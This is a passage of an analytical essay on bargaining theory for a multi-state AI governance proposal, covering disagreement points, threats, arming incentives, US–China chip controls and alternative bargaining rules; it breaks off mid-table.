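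Davidad did not say which world without superintelligence he meant. Elsewhere in the same list, when discussing limits on the system's side effects, he defines the status quo as a course of events in which no powerful AI systems act. If the solver used that definition, a state's lead in the race to build such a system would not improve its bargaining position. If "no superintelligence" only meant that the joint project stopped, the leading state might expect to win the race. Suppose A would have 20 if nobody built anything but expects 40 from racing, while B would have 20 either way. The first reading gives (50, 50) and the second gives (60, 40).

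### Random dictatorship as a benchmark for fair bargaining

Economists have studied a rule much like the one in davidad's reply. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* describes a procedure in which each party is equally likely to make a demand, but the demand must leave everyone else at least as well off as they would be without an agreement. His first example is a seller with an object worth nothing to her and $10 to the only buyer. The seller would demand $10 and the buyer would offer $0. If each has an even chance of setting the terms, the expected price is $5, which splits the gains from trade equally.

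Salamanca distinguishes bargaining ability, meaning skill in argument, from bargaining power, meaning the capacity to help or hurt others and to withstand their threats. The draw equalises ability, but power still affects the result because everyone must do at least as well as they would without an agreement. Salamanca notes that the result therefore depends on the parties' outside options.

The lottery wastes value on a curved frontier. In Salamanca's second example, the seller pays a 60% tax on any income above $5, so she would keep only $7 at a price of $10. The lottery gives her an expected $3.50 and the buyer an expected $5, although a price of $5 would give them $5 each. Salamanca returns to ($5, $5) with Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the tax only removes outcomes the parties would not have agreed on anyway.

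Davidad's procedure would take the wasteful lottery as the disagreement point and maximise the product of gains over it. This gives a price of $4.25, whereas a Nash solution measured from the no-trade point stays at $5. The seller therefore loses $0.75 because of a tax that she would not pay at either price. The random dictator baseline depends on the most extreme outcome each party could choose, so changing those outcomes changes the bargain even when everyone would reject them. This happens under both of davidad's versions, although the limited one excludes the cruellest extremes.

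Private information creates another difficulty. In a third example, the object is worth $5 to the seller if its quality is high and nothing if it is low, and in either case it is worth $5 more to the buyer. Only the seller knows the quality, and the buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is high. The object is worth $7 to the buyer on average, so the seller could demand $7. But a seller with a low-quality object benefits most from that demand, so the buyer would become suspicious and refuse.

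Salamanca, following work by the economist Roger Myerson, argues that the seller should demand the full value of whichever quality she reports, but that if she reports high quality, the sale should go through only 50% of the time. This removes her reason to lie but prevents some worthwhile sales. A state that knows more than its rivals about the world or its own goals would face the same problem, and even a dictator's favourite policy would then be hard to define.

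### Two zealots and the missing improvements

Cederborg agreed that davidad's clarification made the proposal importantly different from the version of CEV he had criticised. He now objected that the proposal might leave the dictator with no options. He imagined two zealots, Gregg and Jeff, who both believe that heretics must suffer but disagree about who the heretics are, and who between them condemn everybody. Helping anyone makes the world worse in the eyes of one of the two, and hurting anyone makes that person worse off. Both zealots also think that an AI that neglects its duty to punish should not exist, so they would prefer a world without superintelligence even to one with an AI that did nothing.

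If a population of billions contains even two people like this, the set of Pareto improvements is empty. Cederborg repeated the argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), where he concluded that limiting an AI to Pareto improvements is not a coherent proposal for a large group.

Ordinary hostility still leaves room for agreements that benefit both sides. If A and B can divide 60 units of gain, and each loses half a unit of utility for every unit the other receives, an equal division leaves each of them 15 units better off. More generally, some division benefits both if the rate at which A minds B's gains, multiplied by the rate at which B minds A's, is below 1. If the product is above 1, no division does. Gregg and Jeff are far above that threshold, because Cederborg stipulates that nothing they were offered would get them to consent. He considers their underlying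 moral instincts fairly common, even if people that rigid are rare.

The number of parties with a veto also matters, because if the stakeholders are states or citizens' assemblies, Gregg can block the agreement only if a whole delegation adopts his view. Davidad asked for proposals "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements for all citizens, so a solver could also accept small losses for a few people. It would then need a way to compare those losses with other people's gains, which the Nash solution was supposed to make unnecessary.

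With fewer parties, the constraint protects people outside the bargain only as far as somebody inside it cares about them. Cederborg gives the example of a bargain between Bob, who thinks half of humanity are heretics who deserve punishment, and Dave, who only wants people's lives to be better on average. Both can agree to a policy that makes the heretics much worse off and everybody else much better off. If the world without superintelligence would be very bad, the heretics' lives can become very bad too, and Dave will still see an improvement. This case is realistic because the plan depends on leaders who fear a catastrophe without it.

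One possible repair is for the solver to compare each policy with a world where the finished system exists but takes no action. Nobody could then reject every policy merely because the system exists. Cederborg replied that some people would not regard an inactive machine as an agent, and would object as soon as it did anything without punishing heretics.

He prefers to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts, though he concedes that the idea is badly underspecified. A could then stop the solver from counting B's wish to hurt A. But many of the demands rival states make of each other, such as disarmament or the return of a province, also express preferences about the other side. If each state could veto those, they would have little left to bargain about.

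Another option is to drop the lottery. Cederborg warns that if majority decisions replace it, a united 51% could hurt the other 49% even if they only mildly wanted to. A Nash solver with a different disagreement point avoids this, as long as it keeps individual rationality. The founders would then need a disagreement point that is harder to corrupt than either of davidad's.

### Boundaries as the place to walk away to

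Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) points out that people can often change the payoff from a failed negotiation in response to what happens during it, although the standard solutions treat each party's payoff as a constant. For example, someone who receives a threat in a business meeting may call the police instead of going home. A no-deal payoff is therefore only meaningful if something protects it.

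For many people that protection is a home they can return to. Critch generalises this to the boundaries that separate living systems from their surroundings, such as skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. To find the disagreement point, he would first ask whether each party has a physically strong boundary to withdraw behind. If not, he would ask whether a social convention protects such a boundary. Failing that, he would look for a rule that the parties would have accepted before knowing which side of it they would be on.

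In the 2022 post, davidad cited Critch's work with Scott Garrabrant as a reason to think people could write down a formal standard of safety. His 2023 list requires the system's plans to respect "the natural boundaries of humans". In both texts, boundaries limit what the AI may do, and he did not propose them as the solver's disagreement point.

A solver could use them that way by defining "no deal" as a world where the parties go their separate ways and nobody violates anyone's person or territory. If A plans to sabotage B's power grid, the solver ignores the damage, and the baseline stays at (20, 20). The table gives the agreed split under each baseline when the outside payoffs start at (20, 20).

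| Baseline | No threats | Cruel policy available to the AI | A threatens sabotage outside, leaving (15, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted random dictator | (50, 50) | (0, 100) | (50, 50) |
| Dictator limited to improvements on "no superintelligence" | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (57.5, 42.5) |
| No violation of boundaries | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |

The last row looks best partly because sabotage is an easy case. A can also hurt B without violating any boundary, for instance by ending their trade. If that would leave B worse off by 10 and A by 2, the baseline becomes (18, 10) and A's share rises to 54. Many people would accept this, since A has no duty to trade. Damming a shared river or jamming a satellite is harder to classify. Where two states claim the same province, they disagree about the boundary itself. Critch observes that wars are largely about violated boundaries and where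 new ones will run, so these disputes are likely to be worst between the states that most need a neutral baseline.

Cederborg also doubts that everyone would accept such a rule in advance, because Gregg and Jeff would refuse any starting point that left heretics unpunished. A solver can calculate from a baseline without their consent, but the parties still have to respect the result, and they will compare it with what they could get by refusing.

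### What happens after a rejection

The review stage lets stakeholders formally refuse. The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point in Nash's theory as a summary of the interaction, presumably a wasteful one, that would follow if the parties failed to agree. A solver can replace that interaction with an imaginary lottery or a world with intact borders, but the stakeholders vote with the real one in mind. What they expect to follow a rejection is a second disagreement point, which the founders cannot set by changing the formula.

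A vote on whether the project goes ahead sometimes helps. Suppose the unrestricted random dictator baseline has led to a split of 0 for A and 100 for B, while A would have 20 if the project stopped. A will vote no, and if A has a veto, B gains nothing from the cruel policy.

The vote can also bring back threats the solver ignored. Suppose the solver proposes (50, 50) from a boundaries baseline, but A has prepared sabotage that would leave the states with (15, 0) after a rejection. If the vote is final, A should accept, because 50 is better than 15. If a rejection sends the policy back to negotiation, A may prefer to hold out for the (57.5, 42.5) its threat would get it in ordinary bargaining. Holding out is worthwhile only if A is more than 82% sure of getting that split, assuming the alternative is (15, 0). A single binding vote would therefore greatly weaken the threat, but only if everyone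 believed there would be no second vote.

It would be hard to convince states that a failed vote was final. In a reply to Critch, Vladimir Nesov suggested that a failed bargain may lead to a harsher encounter, where the parties try again with weaker boundaries, and then to another if that one fails too. A commenter on Cederborg's post about CEV similarly argues that states with large armies will join an agreement only if they prefer it to acting without one.

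Coalitions are important because a weighted majority can decide the review. Suppose A, B and C have equal votes, each would have 20 without a deal, and the solver proposes 33.3 for each. A and B can refuse every policy that gives C more than 20, which would leave them with 40 each. But C can then offer A 45, keep 35 and leave B with 20. For any proposed split, some pair can do better by joining against the third.

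Salamanca's approach includes such partial groups in the calculation. Each partial group commits in advance to what it would do alone, and the full group's solution builds on those commitments. When money can compensate everyone and there is no private information, the result is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the group could form. A solver using this approach would need to know what A and B could build without C, and A and B would have a reason to exaggerate it.

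A majority can also approve a policy that leaves the minority below its real no-deal payoff, even if the solver calculated that everyone would gain. Requiring unanimity would prevent that, but it would also let any stakeholder block the project, including any delegation that thinks like Gregg.

Davidad's 2023 list includes a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button, so that people can change course periodically. When the timer runs out, the stakeholders must bargain again from the positions the first policy left them in. A state that expects this will judge each policy partly by how strong the state would be when the timer runs out, and may reject a policy with large immediate benefits if a rival would end up better armed.

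## What hostile states can do before the solver runs

A state and its rival can both start changing the no-deal payoffs years before anyone runs a solver. Nash modeled this situation in the 1953 journal version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Abreu and Pearce (2007) restate his model as a two-stage game in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*.

### Choosing a threat

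In the first stage, each side independently commits to a threat, which is the action it will take if the talks fail. The payoffs both sides would get if the threats were carried out become the disagreement point. In the second stage, each side receives its payoff from the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point. If they agree, neither side carries out its threat, so the threats matter only through their effect on the terms.

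When A and B divide 100 units, A's share is (100 + dA − dB)/2. The threats therefore affect the split only through the difference dA − dB, which A wants to maximize and B wants to minimize. Any gain for one state is a loss for the other, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game even though both states prefer a deal to no deal. On a curved frontier, they compete over λ × dA − dB instead, where λ is the steepness of the frontier at the agreed outcome.

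Nash proved that the contest has an equilibrium, a pair of threats from which neither state would gain by changing its own threat alone. There may be several such pairs, but they all lead to the same payoffs. A state that chooses its equilibrium threat gets at least that payoff from the deal, whatever the other state threatens.

A threat can involve only a chance of harm. Suppose A arranges for failed talks to carry a one-in-ten risk of a missile strike, in which B would lose 200 units and A would lose 50. The expected losses are 20 for B and 5 for A, and the formula treats them exactly like certain losses of the same size.

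### When both states arm

Suppose each state can arm, which would cut its rival's no-deal payoff by 20 and its own by 5. A state that arms also has to spend 5 units on weapons, which it can't recover even if there is a deal. Only the last column of figures subtracts this spending.

| Who arms | Disagreement point | Deal | Deal minus spending on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (20, 20) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
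| Only A | (15, 0) | (57.5, 42.5) | (52.5, 42.5) |
| Only B | (0, 15) | (42.5, 57.5) | (42.5, 52.5) |
| Both | (−5, −5) | (50, 50) | (45, 45) |

If both states arm, they reach the same deal as if neither had armed, but each is left with 45 after paying for the weapons, and a breakdown now gives (−5, −5) instead of (20, 20). Even so, A does better by arming whatever B does: it gets 52.5 instead of 50 if B stays unarmed, and 45 instead of 42.5 if B arms. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

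Arming adds 7.5 units to a state's share of the deal, so the dilemma disappears if the weapons cost more than that. A risk of breakdown also discourages arming. In the Aberdeen experiment, 20% of pairs who bargained freely failed to agree. At that rate, A would gain 7.5 units four times out of five and lose 5 units the other time, for an average gain of 5, which is what the weapons cost. A solver that always finds an agreement removes this restraint, unless the states think the review vote might fail.

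The example is symmetric, so the two threats cancel out in the deal. If B's weapons could cut A's no-deal payoff by only 10, arming would add 2.5 units to B's share. That is less than the weapons cost, so B would stay unarmed, while A would arm and get 57.5. A's advantage comes entirely from being able to do more damage to B per unit spent.

### Whether a state would carry out its threat

Nash's model assumes that threats are binding, but once talks have failed, A can save 5 units by not using its weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the study of conflict. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that someone who makes this kind of threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the event, and only has an incentive to bind themselves in advance. According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), the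 game theorist Reinhard Selten acknowledged in the 1960s that the cooperative approach to game theory had assumed such problems away.

A threat is worth less when others doubt it. If everyone believes there is a probability q that A would follow through, the threat adds 7.5 × q to A's share. With weapons that cost 5 units, A gains from arming only if q is above two-thirds. A solver that takes its disagreement point from the real world needs a figure for q, so the two states' representatives would argue over how likely A is to follow through while they reviewed the world-model.

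Schelling's negotiators can also bind themselves to a demand. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the seller has to give in. State A could similarly pass a law forbidding it to ratify any deal worth less than 60 units to it. If the no-deal payoffs are (20, 20) and the solver excludes the forbidden splits, it chooses (60, 40), the nearest permitted split to (50, 50). If it wrongly uses A's legal minimum as A's no-deal payoff, it chooses (70, 30). If B passes the same law, no split satisfies both laws.

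The two theories also disagree about which threats are worth making. In Nash's model, A gains nothing from a threat that would cost each state 20 units. Schelling noted that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more, as when the driver of a new car threatens to crash into an old one. Suppose A could irrevocably commit to imposing that loss unless it gets 85 units. B would then get 15 units if it accepted and 0 if it refused. Without the threat, B would refuse, since it would have 20 without a deal.

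### Threats that are already under way

A threat is easier to believe if the state is already doing what it threatens. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two parties interact in every period and collect payoffs while they bargain. They can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, and a rational party can imitate a stubborn one and wait for the other to give in.

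As the chance of meeting a stubborn type approaches zero, each party can secure almost exactly the share that Nash's threat model gives it. To do so, it demands that share and keeps carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side concedes. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) describes enforcing threats as "much less problematic" in this setting than in Nash's original one.

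On a straight frontier with equally patient parties, the party asking for the larger gain over what it earns while waiting has to concede. Suppose B sabotages A throughout the talks while A does nothing, so that A earns 0 a year and B earns 15. If A demands 50 a year and B demands 57.5, A is asking for a gain of 50 and B for a gain of 42.5, so A gives in. If A sabotages B as well, both earn −5. The same demands are then gains of 55 for A and 62.5 for B, so B gives in.

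The result depends on enforceable contracts. Abreu and Pearce note that without them, many different outcomes remain possible even when the parties have reputations to protect. No court could enforce such a contract between rival states. A deployed OAA policy might do so if neither state could alter it afterward, but nothing comparable would bind them before deployment.

If the talks fail permanently, a state's main reason to carry out a threat that also hurts itself is that it expects to bargain again. Schelling pointed out that following through makes later threats more credible. Suppose A would lose 5 units by carrying out its threat, but would gain 7.5 in a later bargain from a reputation for doing so. A should follow through if it is more than two-thirds sure that such a bargain will happen. The shutdown timer in davidad's 2023 list would make the stakeholders bargain again regularly,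 so short deployments give states a reason to build such reputations. If one deployment would settle the balance of power for decades, there may be no later bargain in which a reputation would help.

A state could also use another of Schelling's devices and hand the decision to an agent who has orders to act and no authority to reconsider. But governments often keep more freedom to reconsider. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds.

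Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that nuclear threats meant to make another state comply succeeded about 30% of the time. They argue that nuclear superiority helps mainly when the other side could not have avoided the crisis, because states that can avoid a crisis tend to enter it only when they are well matched. Their figure shows that even enormous destructive power often fails to win concessions, but it may understate the effect of threats because it would miss states that gave way before a crisis began.

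### Racing and sabotage

A state that leads in AI can threaten to continue alone. Suppose that if talks fail, A would race ahead, leaving 40 units for A and 10 for B. The Nash split is then (65, 35). Now suppose that failed talks also carry a risk of catastrophe, which lowers both no-deal payoffs by 30, to (10, −20). The split is still (65, 35), because it depends on the difference dA − dB, which an equal loss to both sides doesn't change. Davidad hoped that leaders' fear of catastrophe would bring them into a joint project. The risk does make agreement more valuable to both sides, but on a straight frontier it doesn't reduce the share that the leader can claim.

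B can respond by threatening to stop A's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading powers already face "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which rivals will sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They could bribe insiders to corrupt training data, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

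Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage is credible because a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Those states would therefore want to stop it even if they had made no threat. In the example, suppose sabotage would end A's race and leave A with 20 and B with 15. B gains 5 units by carrying out the threat, so it needs no special commitment to make the threat credible. The split moves from (65, 35) to (52.5, 47.5), close to what the states would have agreed if A had no lead.

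Sabotage can therefore offset the leverage that a state gets from racing, but the threat of it is also a source of leverage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use that threat to demand inspections of each other's data centres. B could just as well use it to demand a larger share of a joint system. An agreement between A and B would also not protect their project from a state they had left out, which could disable it and leave them with less to share.

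*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that if AI projects became much harder to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to protect projects that well. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. If they are wrong, states would be left with a threat that is much riskier to carry out and therefore harder to believe. They might have to take real risks of war to make it credible.

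Cyberattacks have a different drawback as bargaining threats. A threat works only if the rival knows about it, but a state that describes its method in detail helps the rival fix the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be open about which steps they would take and in what order. This openness may deter a rival without revealing particular vulnerabilities.

### Chip controls in late 2026

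Export controls are closer to Abreu and Pearce's model, because they do damage while talks continue. If A already restricts B's access to chips, A doesn't have to promise to do anything if talks break down. It can leave the restrictions in place and offer to lift them as part of a deal.

The United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In August, China had tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and penalised several US entities in response to other American measures. A ministry spokesperson promised further steps then if the United States added new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's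 countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

China held back after the November restrictions. In November 2025 it had suspended, for about a year, its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on 25 November that the suspension would continue until 27 January 2027. The extension lasts only two months and ends 17 days after the deadline for renewing the two countries' trade truce. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing was waiting to see how Washington enforced the chip rules and was keeping its options for retaliation open. A short extension suits that purpose because China can let the suspension lapse if it dislikes how the rules are enforced.

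The two governments were also cooperating on AI safety. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. The Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules. These steps show that two rivals can work together on AI risks while each keeps economic threats in reserve, though they are far from joint control of a powerful AI system.

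A threat is useful in a negotiation only if the state can also hold it back. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that officials in Beijing saw divisions inside the Trump administration as a cause of the latest chip restrictions. If they are right, China may doubt that concessions to the president would prevent the next round. Restrictions that a leader can't reliably lift still lower the rival's no-deal payoff, but they are less useful to trade for concessions.

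### Why the solver cannot tell these actions apart

The table shows how A's main options affect the two no-deal payoffs.

| What A does | A's no-deal payoff | B's no-deal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages B's AI project | Falls if B retaliates; rises if the project endangered A | Falls |
| Restricts B's access to chips | Falls with lost sales; rises if A benefits from a larger lead | Falls |
| Races ahead alone | Rises if A expects to win and keep control | Falls if A's lead threatens B |
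| Makes more of its own chips | Rises if the factories pay off | Falls only if B used to supply the chips |

A Nash solver receives only the resulting numbers, so A gains as much by raising its own no-deal payoff by 20 as by cutting B's by 20. Starting from (20, 20), the states' combined no-deal payoff would be 60 in the first case and 20 in the second, but this difference doesn't affect the split. A therefore has reason to choose whichever method takes fewer resources, and breaking something of B's may well take fewer than building something of its own.

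More information about A's motives would not fully solve the problem. A government may restrict chip exports both to protect its security and to gain leverage, and its own officials may disagree about which matters more. A baseline that ignores boundary violations would at least separate sabotage from a refusal to trade, but someone would still have to detect the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs have unpredictable results even without interference, which helps attackers avoid detection. B could enter negotiations with a disappointing model and a low no-deal payoff without knowing that A was responsible.

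## Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

When two states divide a fixed total, a Nash solver gives A half a unit for every unit that A's threat takes off B's no-deal payoff. The founders could look for a formula that gives A less. Economists have proposed many alternatives to the Nash solution, and *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main ones. Some reward threats as much as the Nash solution does, and one rewards them more.

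### Four alternatives

- **Egalitarian solution.** Every party gets the same gain over its no-deal payoff, and that gain is as large as possible.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.** A party's ideal payoff is the most it could get while everyone else still got their no-deal payoffs. Each party moves the same fraction of the way from its no-deal payoff to its ideal payoff.
- **Equal-loss solution.** Every party gives up the same amount, measured from its best payoff.
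- **Relative utilitarianism.** The solver rescales each party's utilities so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, then picks the outcome with the largest total.

Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their rule for people who distrust Nash's independence assumption. They replaced that assumption with a monotonicity condition, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other parties' ideal payoffs stay the same. The Nash solution sometimes violates this condition.

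Kıbrıs compares the rules in a negotiation over the tariff a country will charge on European Union goods while it is joining the Union. Both sides get zero if the talks fail. When each side's benefit changes linearly with the tariff, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all set the tariff halfway along the possible range. If the country's benefit levels off as the tariff rises, the Nash solution lowers the tariff to 33% of the range and the other two lower it to 38%.

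The egalitarian solution compares utilities between parties. If all the Union's utilities are doubled in the straight-line case, each step counts as a bigger gain for the Union, so the tariff moves from 50% to 67%, which is worse for the Union. The equal-loss solution moves the tariff to 33%, which favors the Union and so gives a party a reason to exaggerate its utilities. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay at 50%.

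On a straight frontier, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are the same as Nash's. Suppose A and B share 100 units. A's ideal payoff is 100 − dB, so the most A can gain over no deal is 100 − dA − dB, and the same is true of B. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so here both gain equally, as they do under the other two rules. After the threat that moves the disagreement point from (20, 20) to (15, 0), all three rules give (57.5, 42.5).

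Relative utilitarianism does not single out a split here, because both scales run from 0 to 100 and every split therefore has the same total. Kıbrıs mentions picking the midpoint when a utilitarian rule produces a tie, which would give (50, 50) with or without the threat. But if the solver first removes every split that leaves a state below its no-deal payoff, the midpoint of the remaining splits is (57.5, 42.5).

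Equal losses from (100, 100) also give (50, 50), whatever the no-deal payoffs are.

### The same threat on a curved frontier

The rules can choose different outcomes when the frontier is curved. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 100, given by a² + b² = 10,000. Either state could get 100 if the other got nothing, or each could get 70.71. With no-deal payoffs of (20, 20), all the rules choose the equal outcome. The table shows what happens when A's threat changes the no-deal payoffs to (15, 0).

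| Rule | A gets | B gets | A's gain from the threat | B's gain over no deal ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 77.81 | 62.81 | 7.10 | 1.00 |
| Nash | 74.56 | 66.64 | 3.85 | 1.12 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 73.39 | 67.92 | 2.68 | 1.16 |
| Equal loss from (100, 100) | 70.71 | 70.71 | 0 | 1.27 |

The last column shows the reason for this order. The egalitarian solution always keeps the two gains equal, so A must end up exactly 15 units ahead of B, however much B has to give up. The Nash solution takes what B gives up into account by making B's gain λ times A's, where λ is the steepness of the frontier (1.12 at the new outcome).

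The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each state's gain proportional to the most it could gain over its no-deal payoff. After the threat, those maximum gains are 85 units for A and 98.87 for B, so B's gain has to be 1.16 times A's. The equal-loss solution in the table uses only each state's best payoff, and the threat changes neither.

That protection depends on measuring losses from a fixed point. If the solver uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's ideal payoffs instead, A's threat raises A's ideal payoff from 97.98 to 100, because B no longer has to receive 20, but raises B's only to 98.87. Equal losses from these ideals give A 71.27, a gain of 0.56. On the straight frontier, A's ideal rises from 80 to 100 and B's from 80 to 85. The result is (57.5, 42.5) again, so the equal-loss principle by itself gives no protection against threats there.

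The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also more resistant to threats if its ideals are fixed. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) describes a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that sets each party's ideal at the most it could get from any feasible outcome, even one that others would reject. With ideals of (100, 100), A gains 4.05 units from its threat on the straight frontier instead of 7.5, and 2.34 on the quarter circle instead of 2.68.

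Under relative utilitarianism, whether A benefits from a threat depends on where the bottom of each scale is set. If both scales run from 0 to 100, the solver chooses (70.71, 70.71) on the quarter circle and A gains nothing from the threat. If each scale runs from the no-deal payoff to the ideal payoff, the threat leaves A with a shorter range than B, so each of A's units counts for more. A then gets 75.83, a gain of 5.12, which is more than it would get under the Nash solution.

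Using the worst feasible outcome as zero avoids this but brings back the problem of the cruel policy, which was worth −300 to A and 101 to B. The policy stretches A's scale to 400 units, so a unit for A counts for about a quarter as much as a unit for B. On the straight frontier, the solver then gives all 100 units to B. A rule that equalizes the states' losses from their best feasible payoffs gives (49.5, 50.5), barely changed because the policy raises B's best payoff by only one unit.

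### How much each rule encourages arming

These comparisons treat the threat as fixed. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) asked how much two rivals would spend on weapons if they knew which rule would settle their dispute.

In their model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing "butter", which also requires land. Guns raise a party's chance of winning a war for the whole territory, but labour used to make them cannot produce butter. Each extra piece of land adds less output than the last, so both parties prefer a guaranteed share of the land to a gamble on all of it. After choosing how many guns to make, they avoid war by dividing the land by a rule they knew in advance. Their disagreement point is the expected result of a war.

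Anbarci and colleagues compared three bargaining rules. The parties arm most under the egalitarian solution, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal loss, which measures each party's loss from an ideal payoff that depends on the other side's no-deal payoff. Because the parties are identical, each gets half the land under every rule. Only the labour wasted on guns differs, so both parties do best under equal loss and worst under the egalitarian solution.

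The egalitarian solution encourages arming because guns strengthen only the position of the party that makes them, while both parties bear the lost output. When A makes guns, it can make less butter, so the two parties have less surplus to divide. Under equal loss, A's guns also lower A's own ideal payoff, so A bears more of the lost output.

A simple case shows how large the differences can be. Suppose neither party has land of its own, butter equals the square root of land times labour, and a party's chance of winning is its share of all the guns. Solving the model with these assumptions gives:

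| Rule | Labour spent on guns | Butter, compared with no arming |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 45.3% | 74% |
| Nash | 35.4% | 80% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35.0% | 81% |
| Equal loss from ideal payoffs | 26.8% | 86% |

Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proof because it was hard to compare algebraically, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky, as it does here. Even under the best rule in the table, more than a quarter of the labour goes into weapons.

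Their ranking requires identical parties and a curved frontier, because the three rules would respond to threats in the same way on a straight one. When the parties differ greatly, or the disputed land matters little, they may not prefer the same rule. In numerical tests with unequal parties, the researchers found that the differences had to be substantial to change the ranking. Neither the egalitarian nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was the best rule for both sides in any of those cases.

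*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the model to rivals that can also trade with each other. When the gains from trade are large, at least one of the egalitarian and equal-loss solutions can support peace without any arming, whereas the parties always arm to some extent under the Nash solution. When the gains are small, they arm under every rule. Two powers with deep economic ties might therefore gain more from replacing the Nash solution than two that barely trade.

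The founders could go further and measure losses from a fixed point, so that guns cannot affect the division, but in the simple case above a party would then refuse to divide. Neither party would have any reason to arm to improve its share. But if both were unarmed, one could make a single gun and be certain of winning a war. It would then get nearly all the butter it could produce with the whole territory, instead of 71% of that amount from half the land.

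### When a party would rather walk out

The same problem arises without a war. Suppose A would have 20 without a deal and B would have 60. Equal losses from (100, 100) still give (50, 50), so B refuses. The rule has removed A's reason to attack B's fallback, but the states end up with a total of 80 units instead of 100, and A gets 20 when it could have had up to 40.

The central difficulty in making a solver insensitive to threats is that a rule can guarantee each party at least its no-deal payoff only by using those payoffs, which a rival can then try to change. If the rule ignores them, some party may do better by leaving. Kıbrıs notes that the ordinary utilitarian rule, which maximises the unscaled total, ignores the disagreement point and therefore violates individual rationality.

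If 100 units are divided equally, a state walks out only if it would have more than 50 without a deal. A state that expects to win the race to build powerful AI might well believe that it would, and that is the state whose participation matters most to a joint project.

Founders could try to deter states from leaving, for instance by having every member sanction a state that rejects the result. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asked which division a society could most easily sustain when people can break its norms but lose something by doing so. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on what people are assumed to be able to do. Sanctions also lower the departing state's no-deal payoff, so they rely on the same kind of leverage the founders are trying to limit.

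Another approach ignores only the part of a threat that pushes a party below its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal agreement. In *Individual rationality and bargaining*, Diskin and Felsenthal (2007) proposed replacing Nash's disagreement point with a higher reference point. Each party's payoff at that point would be at least this lowest payoff, and at least what the party can secure by acting alone.

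Suppose every efficient policy prevents a catastrophe that would hurt both states, so the frontier runs only from (30, 70) to (70, 30). The reference point is then (30, 30) whether the states would have (20, 20) or (15, 0) without a deal, and a Nash solver using it gives (50, 50) in both cases. This protection against threats is strongest when the joint project has large benefits that nobody can withhold from one state. It disappears when an efficient policy could leave a state with nothing, as on the frontier from (100, 0) to (0, 100).

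### No-deal payoffs as floors

Kıbrıs suggests repairing the utilitarian rule by restricting the choice to individually rational outcomes. The same idea works for equal division. The solver starts from the split it would choose without looking at the no-deal payoffs, and changes it only if a party would get less than its no-deal payoff. It then gives that party exactly its no-deal payoff. The no-deal payoffs become floors, and the solver no longer subtracts them before dividing the rest.

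The next table tests this on the straight frontier, with (50, 50) as the starting split.

| No-deal payoffs before → after A's threat | A's share under Nash | A's share with floors |
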